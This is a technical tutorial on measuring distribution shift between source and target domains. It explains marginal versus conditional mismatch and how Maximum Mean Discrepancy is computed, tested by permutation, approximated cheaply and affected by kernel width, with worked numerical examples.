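# Measuring distribution shift: marginal and conditional mismatch, and Maximum Mean Discrepancy as a proxy for domain discrepancy

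## What can differ between two domains

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a statistical model and the data it is later used on. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a spam filter that is trained on a user's work mailbox and then used on the same person's personal computer. The filter will probably mark many private messages as spam, because it saw hardly any in training. In machine learning, the distribution of the training data is called the source domain, and the distribution the model is applied to is called the target domain. Researchers usually have labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled ones from the target, since labels cost money. They want a number that measures how far apart the two domains are and, if possible, indicates when the model will lose accuracy.

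Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD) is a common way to express the difference between two domains as a single number. It compares a sample from each domain using a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two data points. MMD grows when points resemble their own sample more than they resemble the other one. Researchers often compute it on features, the vectors that a neural network derives from its inputs, instead of on the raw inputs. The relationship between MMD and accuracy depends on which part of the distribution has changed.

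### Two ways to take a joint distribution apart

A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, which assigns a probability to every combination of an input and a label. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain more narrowly, as a distribution over inputs plus a fixed function that labels them. The joint definition also allows identical inputs to have different labels, as when two patients have the same test result but different illnesses.

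Any joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Here P(X) describes which inputs turn up and how often, and P(Y|X) gives the label probabilities for a particular input. P(Y) gives the share of each label, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs of one class look like. Both lines describe the same object. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, recommend the factorisation through P(Y|X) for problems where the input causes the label, and the one through P(X|Y) where the label causes the input. The usual kinds of shift hold one factor fixed or let it move:

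- Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, has the example of a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then receives cartoons. The inputs are new, but a cartoon cat is still a cat.
- Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. During an epidemic more of the people in a waiting room have influenza, and influenza produces the same symptoms as before. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) ties this kind to problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.
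- Concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes, so that the same input calls for a different label or a different label probability. Redko and colleagues' mailbox gives a case: the e-mails stay the same, but the task changes from finding spam to finding hoaxes.

Papers name these shifts inconsistently. González and colleagues list seven other names for what they call prior probability shift, including "label shift" and "target shift". "Label-conditional" has two opposite readings. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, the "label conditional" is P(Y|X), the distribution of the label given the input. In other work it is P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs given the label. Tachet des Combes and colleagues write "conditional label distributions" for the distributions of features within each class, and Zhao and colleagues use "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y). "Concept shift" sometimes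 has a wider meaning that also covers a change in P(X|Y) under constant label shares. Tasche (2022) uses it this way in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, following the taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues. The distinction matters because comparing P(X|Y) and comparing P(Y|X) can give opposite answers for the same two domains.

### One classifier and two targets

Let X and Y each take the values 0 and 1. In the source domain, P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.9 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.1. The best classifier predicts Y = X. It is right 90% of the time for each value of X, so its overall accuracy is 90%.

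In target A, X = 1 is much more common than in the source, with P(X=1) = 0.9, but P(Y|X) is the same. The classifier's accuracy stays at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Target B has the same P(X) as the source, but the two conditional probabilities are swapped, so P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.1 and P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.9. The classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1.

| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X=1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
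| P(Y=1) | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1) given X=1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| P(Y=1) given X=0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| P(X=1) given Y=1 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.1 |
| P(X=1) given Y=0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy of "predict Y = X" | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Any statistic that compares only the inputs ranks these targets in the wrong order. The measured difference is large for A, where the classifier loses no accuracy, and zero for B, where it does worse than random guessing. A better kernel or a larger sample cannot help, because B's inputs have exactly the same distribution as the source's, and its label proportions are the same too.

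Target A is a pure covariate shift, but P(Y) and P(X|Y) both differ from the source. Of 100 target cases, 90 have X=1, and 81 of these have Y=1. The other ten have X=0, and one of these has Y=1. So 82 cases have Y=1, compared with 50 per 100 in the source. Of those 82, 81 (98.8%) have X=1, compared with 90% in the source. Of the 18 cases with Y=0, nine (50%) have X=1, compared with 10% in the source. An analyst who compared P(X|Y) would therefore find a sizeable conditional mismatch, even though P(Y|X) is the same in both domains.

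A pure label shift can also be a concept shift by the definition above. If P(X|Y) stays the same as in the source and P(Y=1) rises to 0.9, then by Bayes' rule P(Y=1|X=1) rises to 0.988 and P(Y=1|X=0) to 0.5. González and colleagues note that a classifier's probabilities therefore need recalibrating after a change in label shares, even though the meaning of each class is the same.

Covariate shift and label shift can coincide. González and colleagues describe two classes whose inputs are spread evenly over separate intervals of a line. Changing the class proportions changes P(X) and P(Y) but leaves P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) the same. To keep the two categories distinct, they require that covariate shift also change P(X|Y). A shift can also combine the two types. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies shifts in which the ratio of target to source probability is a function of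 X times a function of Y, and shows that every such shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

### How covariate shift can lower accuracy

Accuracy held in target A because the classifier errs equally often on both inputs, which is unusual. If the source instead has P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.4, copying the input is still the best rule, but it now errs in 10% of the cases with X=1 and 40% of those with X=0, and its source accuracy is 75%. Accuracy falls to 63% in a target with 90% zeros and rises to 87% in a target with 90% ones, even though both targets are equally far from the source in P(X).

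Under covariate shift, the error rate at each input stays fixed, so the target error is the average of these rates weighted by the target's P(X). An analyst can therefore estimate it from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs by weighting each source example by P_T(x)/P_S(x), where T and S stand for target and source. In the target with 90% zeros, the weights are 1.8 for X=0 and 0.2 for X=1, and the weighted error is 37%, which equals the true target error.

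Reweighting source examples fails where the target contains inputs that the source lacks, because there are no source examples there to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example in which the inputs are points in a square. Source points fall in the upper left and lower right quarters, target points fall in the other two, and the label is 1 in the upper half of the square. In the source, the rules "upper half" and "left half" pick out the same points, so neither makes errors. In the target, "upper half" is always right and "left half" is always wrong. P(Y|X) is the same in both domains, but no method can tell from the labelled source data and unlabelled target data which rule is correct.

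Thin coverage of a region causes a similar but milder problem. González and colleagues describe regions of the input space that are barely represented in the training data but later become common. The model estimates P(Y|X) poorly there, even if the true P(Y|X) is stable. Coverage also depends on direction. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) gives a pair of distributions for which transfer works from P to Q but not from Q to P. MMD is symmetric, so it cannot show which domain covers the other.

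### What unlabelled target data can reveal

Comparing P(X) across domains requires only inputs, as does comparing the distributions of features or of the classifier's predictions. Comparing P(Y), P(X|Y) or P(Y|X), or estimating target accuracy, requires target labels or an assumption that replaces them.

An analyst who sees only target A's inputs, 90% of them ones, will estimate a different share of label 1 depending on what they assume about the shift. If P(Y|X) has not changed, the share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If instead P(X|Y) has not changed, the share q must satisfy 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.9, which gives q = 1, so every case has label 1. If P(Y|X) has flipped as in target B, the share is 0.18 and the classifier is wrong nine times in ten. All three assumptions fit the unlabelled data exactly. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general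 point that covariate shift and label shift cannot be distinguished without target labels, and *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) adds that estimates under the two assumptions "tend to differ conspicuously". Without any assumption about the shift, as Tasche writes in the 2026 paper, meaningful prediction of the target labels or their distribution is not feasible.

When label shift holds, the ratio of target to source label shares can be estimated without target labels, and the calculation of q above is a simple case of this. Tachet des Combes and colleagues tabulate how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class in the source, record how often it predicts each class in the target, and solve for the ratio. The solution is unique if the table, read as a matrix, is invertible. They prove that the method also works when P(X|Y) differs between the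 domains, provided the distribution of features within each class does not.

*A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) stresses that covariate shift and label shift are not symmetric in practice, because the target's P(X) is available and its P(Y) is not. Bouvier, Very and colleagues (2019) note in *Hidden Covariate Shift* that weights that depend on X can therefore be computed directly from the source and target inputs, while weights that depend on Y require estimated target labels.

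Even with target labels and only a handful of classes, P(Y|X) is harder to compare across domains than P(X|Y). One can sort both samples by label and compare P(X|Y) class by class, but the same input rarely occurs in both samples. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that each input is labelled only in its own domain, so its label in the other domain is never observed. One can fit a model of the label in each domain and subtract one from the other, but the difference then contains the errors of both models, and it may involve many features even when the true change involves only a few.

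### The kind of shift depends on where one measures it

A neural network maps the raw input X to features Z = g(X), and the same two domains can have one kind of shift in X and another in Z.

The smallest example uses target A again. Let g send X=0 and X=1 to the same value. P(Z) is then identical in source and target, and MMD on the features is zero. But P(Y=1|Z) is now the overall share of label 1, which is 0.5 in the source and 0.82 in target A. A covariate shift in X has become a concept shift in Z. Johansson and colleagues give the general formula, which for discrete inputs reads

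P_T(Y|z) = Σ P(Y|x) P_T(x) / Σ P_T(x),

where both sums run over the inputs x that g maps to z. The label probability at z is an average over the inputs that g has merged, and each domain takes that average with its own P(X) as weights. Equal P(Y|X) therefore does not give equal P(Y|Z).

Tasche (2022) gives a less artificial example. The input is a single measurement, and in the source domain it is normally distributed around 0 in one class and around 1.5 in the other. In the target domain the measurements centre on 2.5, but P(Y|X) is the same. If the measurement is replaced by a yes-or-no feature for whether it exceeds a threshold, covariate shift no longer holds, whatever the threshold.

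Covariate shift in the inputs X does not always carry over to the features Z = g(X). Johansson and colleagues held that it does so in general only if g is invertible, that is, if it merges no inputs. Tasche proved that a weaker condition is enough, namely that Z keeps all the information in X about the label in the source, so that P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X) there. Covariate shift then carries over to Z for every target whose inputs the source covers. A network can therefore discard shades of grey that are unrelated to the label. But if it merges inputs with different label probabilities in the source, covariate shift fails to carry over for at least one target whose inputs the source covers.

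Any feature map g preserves label shift. If the inputs within each class have the same distribution in both domains, so do the features. No g can remove the shift, because g changes the inputs and leaves the label shares as they were. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) states this as an impossibility theorem. P(Y) is the average of P(Y|Z) over P(Z), so if the label shares differ and the features are forced to match, P(Y|Z) has to differ. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) also concludes that alignment under label shift induces concept shift in the feature space. P(Y|Z) can differ after alignment even when the label shares are equal. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed with equal label shares, a feature map that aligns the inputs perfectly turns the two domains' labelling rules into exact opposites.

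A feature map can also remove a concept shift. Bouvier and colleagues use the term hidden covariate shift for cases where P(Y|X) changes between domains but P(Y|Z) stays the same for some representation Z. For example, blurred photographs might show cows on grass and camels on sand in the source domain, and the other way round in the target. The probability of "cow" given the whole picture then changes, because the background is evidence for a different animal in each domain, but the probability given only the animal's outline can stay the same.

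## How Maximum Mean Discrepancy is computed and tested

Maximum Mean Discrepancy compares two domains by turning two sets of vectors, either raw inputs or their representations in a feature space, into one number. The method began in biology. *Integrating Structured Biological Data by Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Borgwardt et al., 2006) used it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. For example, when two laboratories measure gene activity in the same type of tissue, biologists want to know whether they can pool the results or whether a difference in procedure has shifted them. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton et al., 2006) developed two versions of the test, and *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton et al., 2012) gave the now-standard account.

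### From a difference in means to a distance

If two distributions are the same, every function has the same average under both. If they differ, at least one bounded continuous function has different averages. MMD is the largest such difference within a chosen set of functions F:

MMD(P_S, P_T) = max over f in F of ( E_S[f(X)] − E_T[f(X)] )

E_S and E_T are the averages over the source and target inputs. F must be neither too large nor too small. If F contained all bounded continuous functions and the samples shared no point, some very jagged function in F would equal 1 at every source point and −1 at every target point, even if both samples came from the same distribution. If F contained too few functions, real differences would go undetected.

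Gretton and colleagues take F from the kernel. Fix one argument of the kernel at a point x, and what remains, k(x, ·), is a function of the other argument. For the Gaussian kernel k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2), it is a bell-shaped bump with its peak at x. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, form the kernel's function space, which mathematicians call a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Every function in it has a length, or norm. For f = Σ a_i k(x_i, ·) the squared norm is

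‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j)

and it is large for functions that are tall or change steeply. F is the unit ball, the set of functions with norm at most 1. Some cap of this kind is necessary, because multiplying a function by ten also multiplies its difference in means by ten.

The space has an inner product, written ⟨f, g⟩, with a useful property: the value of a function at a point is its inner product with the bump at that point, f(x) = ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩. Averaging both sides over the source inputs gives

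E_S[f(X)] = ⟨f, μ_S⟩, where μ_S = E_S[k(X, ·)].

The function μ_S is the mean embedding of the source distribution, the average of the bumps over all its points. The target has a mean embedding μ_T in the same way, so the difference in means for any f is ⟨f, μ_S − μ_T⟩. Among functions of norm at most 1, this inner product is largest for the one that points in the same direction as μ_S − μ_T, and its value there is the length of that difference. Therefore

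MMD(P_S, P_T) = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖.

The advantage of using the kernel's unit ball as the function class F is that the maximum has a closed form. The search over infinitely many functions reduces to a distance between two points in the function space. Gretton and colleagues list other familiar distances that come from other choices of F, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions, and the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

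### Three averages of kernel values

Squaring the distance gives ⟨μ_S, μ_S⟩ + ⟨μ_T, μ_T⟩ − 2⟨μ_S, μ_T⟩. The inner product of two bumps is the kernel value at their centres, ⟨k(x, ·), k(x', ·)⟩ = k(x, x'), so each of the three terms is an average of kernel values:

MMD² = E[k(s, s')] + E[k(t, t')] − 2 E[k(s, t)]

Here s and s' are independent draws from the source, and t and t' are independent draws from the target. MMD² is the average similarity of two source points plus the average similarity of two target points, minus twice the average similarity of a source point and a target point. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, such as the Gaussian, MMD² lies between 0 and 2. Computing it doesn't require estimating either distribution's density, which would be much harder for vectors with hundreds of entries.

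To estimate MMD² from m source points and n target points, an analyst replaces the three expectations by averages over the samples. There are two common ways to do this. One includes the pairs in which a point meets itself, and the other leaves them out:

Biased: (1/m²) Σ k(s_i, s_j) + (1/n²) Σ k(t_i, t_j) − (2/mn) Σ k(s_i, t_j), over all pairs.

Unbiased: the same, except that the sums within each sample run over i ≠ j only, and their divisors are m(m−1) and n(n−1).

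With the Gaussian kernel above, the kernel value is 1 for two equal points, exp(−0.5) = 0.6065 for points one apart and exp(−2) = 0.1353 for points two apart. If the source sample is {0, 1} and the target sample is {1, 2}, the four pairs between the samples are (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and their average kernel value is (0.6065 + 0.1353 + 1 + 0.6065)/4 = 0.5871.

| Average kernel value | With self-pairs (biased) | Without self-pairs (unbiased) |
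|---|---|---|
| Within {0, 1} | 0.8033 | 0.6065 |
| Within {1, 2} | 0.8033 | 0.6065 |
| Between the samples | 0.5871 | 0.5871 |
| Estimate of MMD² | 0.432 | 0.039 |

The estimates differ by a factor of eleven, entirely because of the self-pairs. A point's similarity to itself is 1 whatever the distribution, so self-pairs raise the averages within each sample but not the average between samples. They make up 1/m of the ordered pairs in a sample of m, or half in a sample of two, so the bias fades as the sample grows.

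The bias matters more when the shift is small. If both samples come from the source domain of the two-target example, where X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true MMD² is zero. The biased estimate, however, averages 0.393/m, which is about 0.039 for ten points in each sample and 0.0004 for a thousand. A real shift of P(X=1) from 0.5 to 0.6 has an MMD² of only 0.008. When some target domains have few examples and others have many, ranking them by the biased estimate therefore tends to place those with few examples too far from the source.

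The unbiased estimate of MMD² is right on average but can be negative. For the identical samples {0, 1} and {0, 1}, it is −0.393, while the biased estimate is zero. A negative number has no real square root, which is one reason to report MMD² instead of MMD. Gretton and colleagues prove that, for any bounded kernel and two samples of size m, the error of the biased estimate of MMD shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or faster.

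### What the witness function shows, and what a zero guarantees

The function at which the maximum occurs is the witness function. Up to a constant, its value at a point x is the average similarity of x to the source minus its average similarity to the target:

f*(x) ∝ E_S[k(s, x)] − E_T[k(t, x)]

For the samples {0, 1} and {1, 2}, the bumps at the shared point 1 cancel, and the right-hand side is half of k(0, x) − k(2, x). It equals 0.432 at x = 0, zero at x = 1 and −0.432 at x = 2. Its mean is 0.216 on the source sample and −0.216 on the target sample, and the difference, 0.432, is again the biased MMD². Dividing the function by its norm, 0.658, brings it into the unit ball and makes the difference in means 0.658, which is the MMD.

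A plot of the witness function shows where two distributions differ as well as by how much. Gretton and colleagues drew 20,000 points to compare a Gaussian with a Laplace distribution of the same mean and variance. Their witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

A zero MMD implies that the distributions are equal only for some kernels. With the linear kernel k(x, x') = xx', MMD is the absolute difference between the two means, so it is zero for the samples {0, 2} and {1, 1}. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD also depends on the variances, but it is still zero for two distributions that have the same mean and variance and different tail weights. With the Gaussian kernel, the biased MMD² between {0, 2} and {1, 1} is 0.355.

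A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are the same. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic for vectors of any dimension. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) describes the mean embedding as a map that, under mild conditions, loses no information.

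The guarantee covers only the variable that enters the kernel. Debes and Tuytelaars (2026) prove in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* that the MMD between the distributions of g(X) with kernel k equals the MMD between the distributions of X with kernel k(g(x), g(x')). If g merges two inputs, the combined kernel treats them as the same point, so it is not characteristic for X even when k is characteristic for the features. This is why the feature map that merged 0 and 1 gave an MMD of zero.

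The guarantee also concerns whole distributions, but an analyst has only samples. Gretton and colleagues give an example in which two different distributions can produce samples that look the same. They draw m² points from a distribution P and let Q be the distribution that picks one of these points at random. If P is continuous, Q differs from it because Q can produce only finitely many values. But a sample of m points from Q has a more than 60% chance of containing no repeats, and such a sample looks exactly like m draws from P. With 100 observations and a Q built from 10,000 points, no test can reliably distinguish P from Q. At a fixed sample size, a test can have good power against only some differences between distributions.

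### The two targets again

The formula simplifies for distributions over a finite set of points. Debes and Tuytelaars write it as MMD² = Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j k(x_i, x_j), where w_i is the source probability of point i minus its target probability.

In the two-target example the points are 0 and 1. Write p for P(X=1) in the source and q for P(X=1) in the target. The weight is p − q at the point 1 and −(p − q) at the point 0. Both self-similarities are 1, and the similarity between the points is c = exp(−0.5) = 0.6065. The sum has two terms of (p − q)² and two of −c(p − q)², so

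MMD² = 2(1 − c)(p − q)².

For target A, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.9, this is 2 × 0.3935 × 0.16 = 0.126. For target B, with p = q = 0.5, it is zero.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1), against 0.5 in the source | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P(Y\|X) | same as source | reversed |
| MMD² on the inputs | 0.126 | 0 |
| Accuracy, against 90% in the source | 90% | 10% |

For target A, the value is 0.16 with the linear kernel and 0.32 with a kernel that is 1 for equal points and 0 otherwise. For target B, it is zero under every kernel because the weights w are zero.

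MMD on the inputs measures only marginal mismatch. The labels do not appear in any of the three averages, so a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged cannot affect them. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) likewise distinguishes MMD, which compares marginal distributions, from the separate conditional versions needed to compare P(Y|X). A later section describes these conditional versions.

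The formula squares p − q, so a target with 90% zeros and a target with 90% ones both have an MMD² of 0.126. In the variant with uneven error rates, however, accuracy falls on the first target and rises on the second.

### The permutation test

Two finite samples from the same distribution almost never give an MMD estimate of exactly zero, so an analyst who gets 0.02 wants to know whether chance alone would often produce a value that large. A two-sample test compares the estimate with a threshold. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis that the two distributions are equal. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) states the usual requirement that the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis be at most a level α, often 0.05. The power of the test is the chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when the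 distributions differ.

Finding the threshold is awkward, because the estimate has no standard distribution under the null hypothesis. In large samples, the unbiased estimate times the sample size behaves like an infinite weighted sum of squared normal variables, each less its mean, with weights that depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of the data. The usual solution is to let the data supply the threshold by shuffling. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out the procedure, which for two samples runs as follows:

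1. Compute the MMD estimate for the real samples.
2. Pool all m + n points, shuffle them, call the first m points "source" and the rest "target", and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The shuffled values show how the estimate varies when the labels "source" and "target" carry no information.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the real value exceeds the threshold that cuts off the top fraction α of the shuffled values.

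The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, whose estimate is at least as large as the real estimate. The test is valid at any sample size because every division of the pooled points into "source" and "target" is equally likely if the two distributions are equal and the points are independent draws.

The two-point samples are small enough to list every division. The pooled points are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and there are six ways to choose two of them as the source. In four of the six, each group contains one of the 1s, and the biased MMD² is 0.432, the same as for the real samples. In the other two, one group is {0, 2} and the other is {1, 1}, and the value is 0.355. The p-value is therefore 4/6, or 0.67. Although 0.432 is large on a scale that ends at 2, here it is no evidence of a difference. No pair of two-point samples could reach the 0.05 level, because swapping the two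 groups leaves the estimate unchanged, so at least two of the six divisions always tie. Samples of equal size need at least four points each, which gives 70 divisions, for a p-value below 0.05 to be possible.

The choice between the biased and the unbiased estimate affects the size of the MMD value much more than the test result, because pairing each point with itself inflates the biased estimate on the shuffled data too. Reddi and colleagues saw no perceivable difference in power between the two.

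Shuffling needs more care when the data come from several sources. If both samples contain day and night photographs in different proportions, and that difference is of no interest, the analyst can shuffle the day photographs and the night photographs separately. Shekhar, Kim and Ramdas (2022), in *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test*, mention such restricted permutations for data collected in two different situations.

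### Cheaper tests

Both estimators compare every point with every other, so computation grows with the square of the sample size. With 10,000 points from each domain, the table of kernel values has 400 million entries and takes up 3.2 gigabytes at eight bytes an entry. Shekhar and colleagues note that a permutation test with 200 permutations computes the statistic 201 times, and that analysts usually choose between 100 and 1,000. If the table fits in memory, the test needs to compute the kernel values only once, but it still has to sum them in a new grouping for each permutation.

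One way to avoid shuffling is to use a threshold that holds for every distribution. Gretton and colleagues derive one for a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and m points in each sample. The test rejects if the biased estimate of MMD (not MMD²) is at least √(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))), which is 3.45 × √(2/m) for α = 0.05. This threshold is high because it has to cover the worst case. The MMD between the source and target A is √0.126 = 0.355, and the threshold falls below that only once each sample has about 190 points. If the samples contain exactly 50% and 90% ones, the permutation test rejects with only 20 points each, at a p-value of 0.014.

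Another way is to compare fewer pairs. Gretton and colleagues also define a linear-time statistic, which goes through the data once and uses each point in a single comparison. It takes two source points and two target points at a time, computes

k(s_1, s_2) + k(t_1, t_2) − k(s_1, t_2) − k(s_2, t_1),

and averages the results. The statistic is unbiased and suits data streams, because the computer can discard each group of four after use. The price is noise. For the samples {0, 1} and {1, 2} it gives 0.078 if the target points arrive in the order 1, 2 and zero if they arrive in the order 2, 1. The mean of these is 0.039, the unbiased estimate from the table. Shekhar and colleagues report that the linear-time test, and tests that average over small blocks of data, lose power by factors that grow with the sample size.

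Random Fourier features use all the points but approximate the kernel. The Gaussian kernel used here equals the average of cos(ω(x − x')) over frequencies ω drawn from a standard normal distribution. Since cos(ω(x − x')) = cos(ωx)cos(ωx') + sin(ωx)sin(ωx'), the analyst can draw R frequencies, turn each point into a list of 2R sines and cosines, and average the lists within each domain. The squared distance between the two average lists, divided by R, approximates MMD². For a fixed R, computing time grows linearly with the sample size rather than quadratically.

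A single frequency can miss a difference. At ω = π, the points 0, 1 and 2 have cosines 1, −1 and 1 and sines of zero, so the samples {0, 1} and {1, 2} have the same average cosine and sine, and the approximate MMD² is zero. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, prove that for any fixed R there are infinitely many pairs of different distributions for which the test rejects hardly more often than its false alarm rate, even with unlimited data. If R grows with the sample size, however slowly, the power against any fixed difference tends to 1. Choi and Kim also show that, for sufficiently smooth distributions, a well-chosen R lets the test detect differences as small as the full test can, up to a constant factor, in less than quadratic time. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025)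 proposes a different approximation for the same purpose, representing the kernel functions through a small subset of the data points.

Shekhar and colleagues keep the quadratic running time but remove the permutations. They split each sample in half. One half of the source and one half of the target give one estimate of μ_S − μ_T, and the remaining halves give another. Their statistic, cross-MMD, is the inner product of the two estimates divided by its estimated standard deviation. Because the two estimates come from separate data, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution when the domains are equal. The analyst computes it once and rejects equality at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.645.

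Splitting the data lowers the test's power. Shekhar and colleagues estimate the loss with a rule of thumb based on known results for Gaussian data. If cross-MMD has 50% power at the 0.05 level, its average value is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The permutation test on the same data behaves as if that distance were √2 times as large, or 2.33, which gives it about 75% power. In their experiments on pairs of Gaussians with different means, using 200 permutations, the rule accurately predicted the permutation test's power. In similar experiments with 200 points per sample and up to 500 dimensions, cross-MMD did slightly worse than full MMD and much better than the linear-time and block versions. It is also hundreds of times faster than the permutation test because it avoids the repeated computation.

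*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) proposes another quadratic-time statistic that is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis, so it also needs no permutations.

### The size of MMD and the p-value

MMD estimates how far apart two distributions are, in units that depend on the kernel. The p-value is the chance of getting an estimate at least as large as the observed one if the distributions were equal. It depends on both the distance and the amount of data.

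Suppose the source sample contains exactly 50% ones and the sample from Target A exactly 90%. The biased estimate of MMD² is then 0.126 at every sample size, but the permutation p-value falls as the samples grow. With ten points in each sample it is 0.14, and an analyst would not reject the null hypothesis. With 20 it is 0.014, and with 100 it is below one in a million.

The reverse case, where a test rejects but accuracy holds, is common with large datasets. If P(X=1) is 0.50 in the source and 0.51 in the target, MMD² is 0.00008. With a million points from each domain, the difference in proportions is about 14 standard deviations from zero, and any sensible test rejects, yet the classifier's accuracy is still 90%. With enough data, a test with a characteristic kernel will detect even the smallest difference in P(X), so a tiny p-value on a large dataset is not a reason to expect the classifier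 to do worse.

Debes and Tuytelaars prove that MMD² is linear in the kernel, so multiplying the kernel by ten multiplies MMD² by ten. The permutation p-value does not change, because every shuffled value grows by the same factor. MMD² values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the kernel and features are the same. The kernel width, which the next section covers, also changes MMD².

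## How features, kernel and sample size shape the result

An analyst can correct for a kernel's scale by dividing, but not for its width, because the width determines which differences between two domains count. The general Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the two vectors and σ is the width. The worked examples so far used σ = 1.

### The two limits of the Gaussian kernel

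Suppose σ is much larger than the distances in the data. The exponent is then close to zero, and since exp(−u) is close to 1 − u for small u, each kernel value is about 1 − ‖x − x'‖²/(2σ²). In the formula for MMD² the ones cancel, because 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and only the distances remain:

MMD² ≈ ( 2E‖s − t‖² − E‖s − s'‖² − E‖t − t'‖² ) / (2σ²)

Let m_S and m_T be the mean vectors of the two domains, and V_S and V_T their total variances, summed over all coordinates. The average squared distance is 2V_S between two source points, 2V_T between two target points, and V_S + V_T + ‖m_S − m_T‖² between a source point and a target point. The variances cancel too, which leaves

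MMD² ≈ ‖m_S − m_T‖² / σ².

With a very wide Gaussian kernel, MMD therefore depends almost entirely on the difference in means. The kernel is still characteristic, so differences in spread or shape also contribute, but only through terms divided by σ⁴ or higher powers of σ.

Now suppose σ is much smaller than the distances in the data. The kernel value of any two different points is practically zero, while the value of a point with itself is still 1. In the biased estimate only the self-pairs survive, m of the m² source pairs and n of the n² target pairs, so the estimate is

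1/m + 1/n

for any two samples without repeated points, whatever the data. The unbiased estimate goes to zero. A permutation test cannot help, because every reshuffling of the points gives the same value.

The pairs of samples from the previous section show what happens between the limits. The pair {0, 1} and {1, 2} differs in mean, while the pair {0, 2} and {1, 1} differs only in spread.

| Biased MMD² | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1 | σ = 10 |
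|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {1, 2} | 0.5 | 0.432 | 0.0099 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 1} | 1.5 | 0.355 | 0.00007 |

With the narrow kernel, the pair that differs in spread is three times as far apart as the other pair. With σ = 1 it is slightly closer than the other pair, and with the wide kernel its MMD² is more than a hundred times smaller than the other pair's. (The narrow-kernel values differ from 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 because these tiny samples contain repeated points.) All three columns use the same data, and none is the correct one.

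### A published table close to the floor

The floor of 1/m + 1/n seems to account for most of one set of MMD values published in *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025). The paper fine-tunes Google's model PaliGemma on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about pictures, and measures how far other datasets lie from it. One of its measures is MMD on the model's embeddings, computed with 1,000 examples per dataset and a Gaussian kernel with gamma = 1.0 (gamma is 1/(2σ²), so σ is 0.71). All values are multiplied by 10,000.

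With 1,000 points in each sample, 1/m + 1/n is 0.002, or 20 on the table's scale. Across six kinds of embedding, the in-distribution data score between 20.02 and 20.17. IV-VQA, which removes objects irrelevant to the answer from the pictures, scores between 20.06 and 20.20. A biased estimate with a far too narrow kernel would produce this pattern, but this explanation is inferred from the numbers, since the paper does not state which estimator it used.

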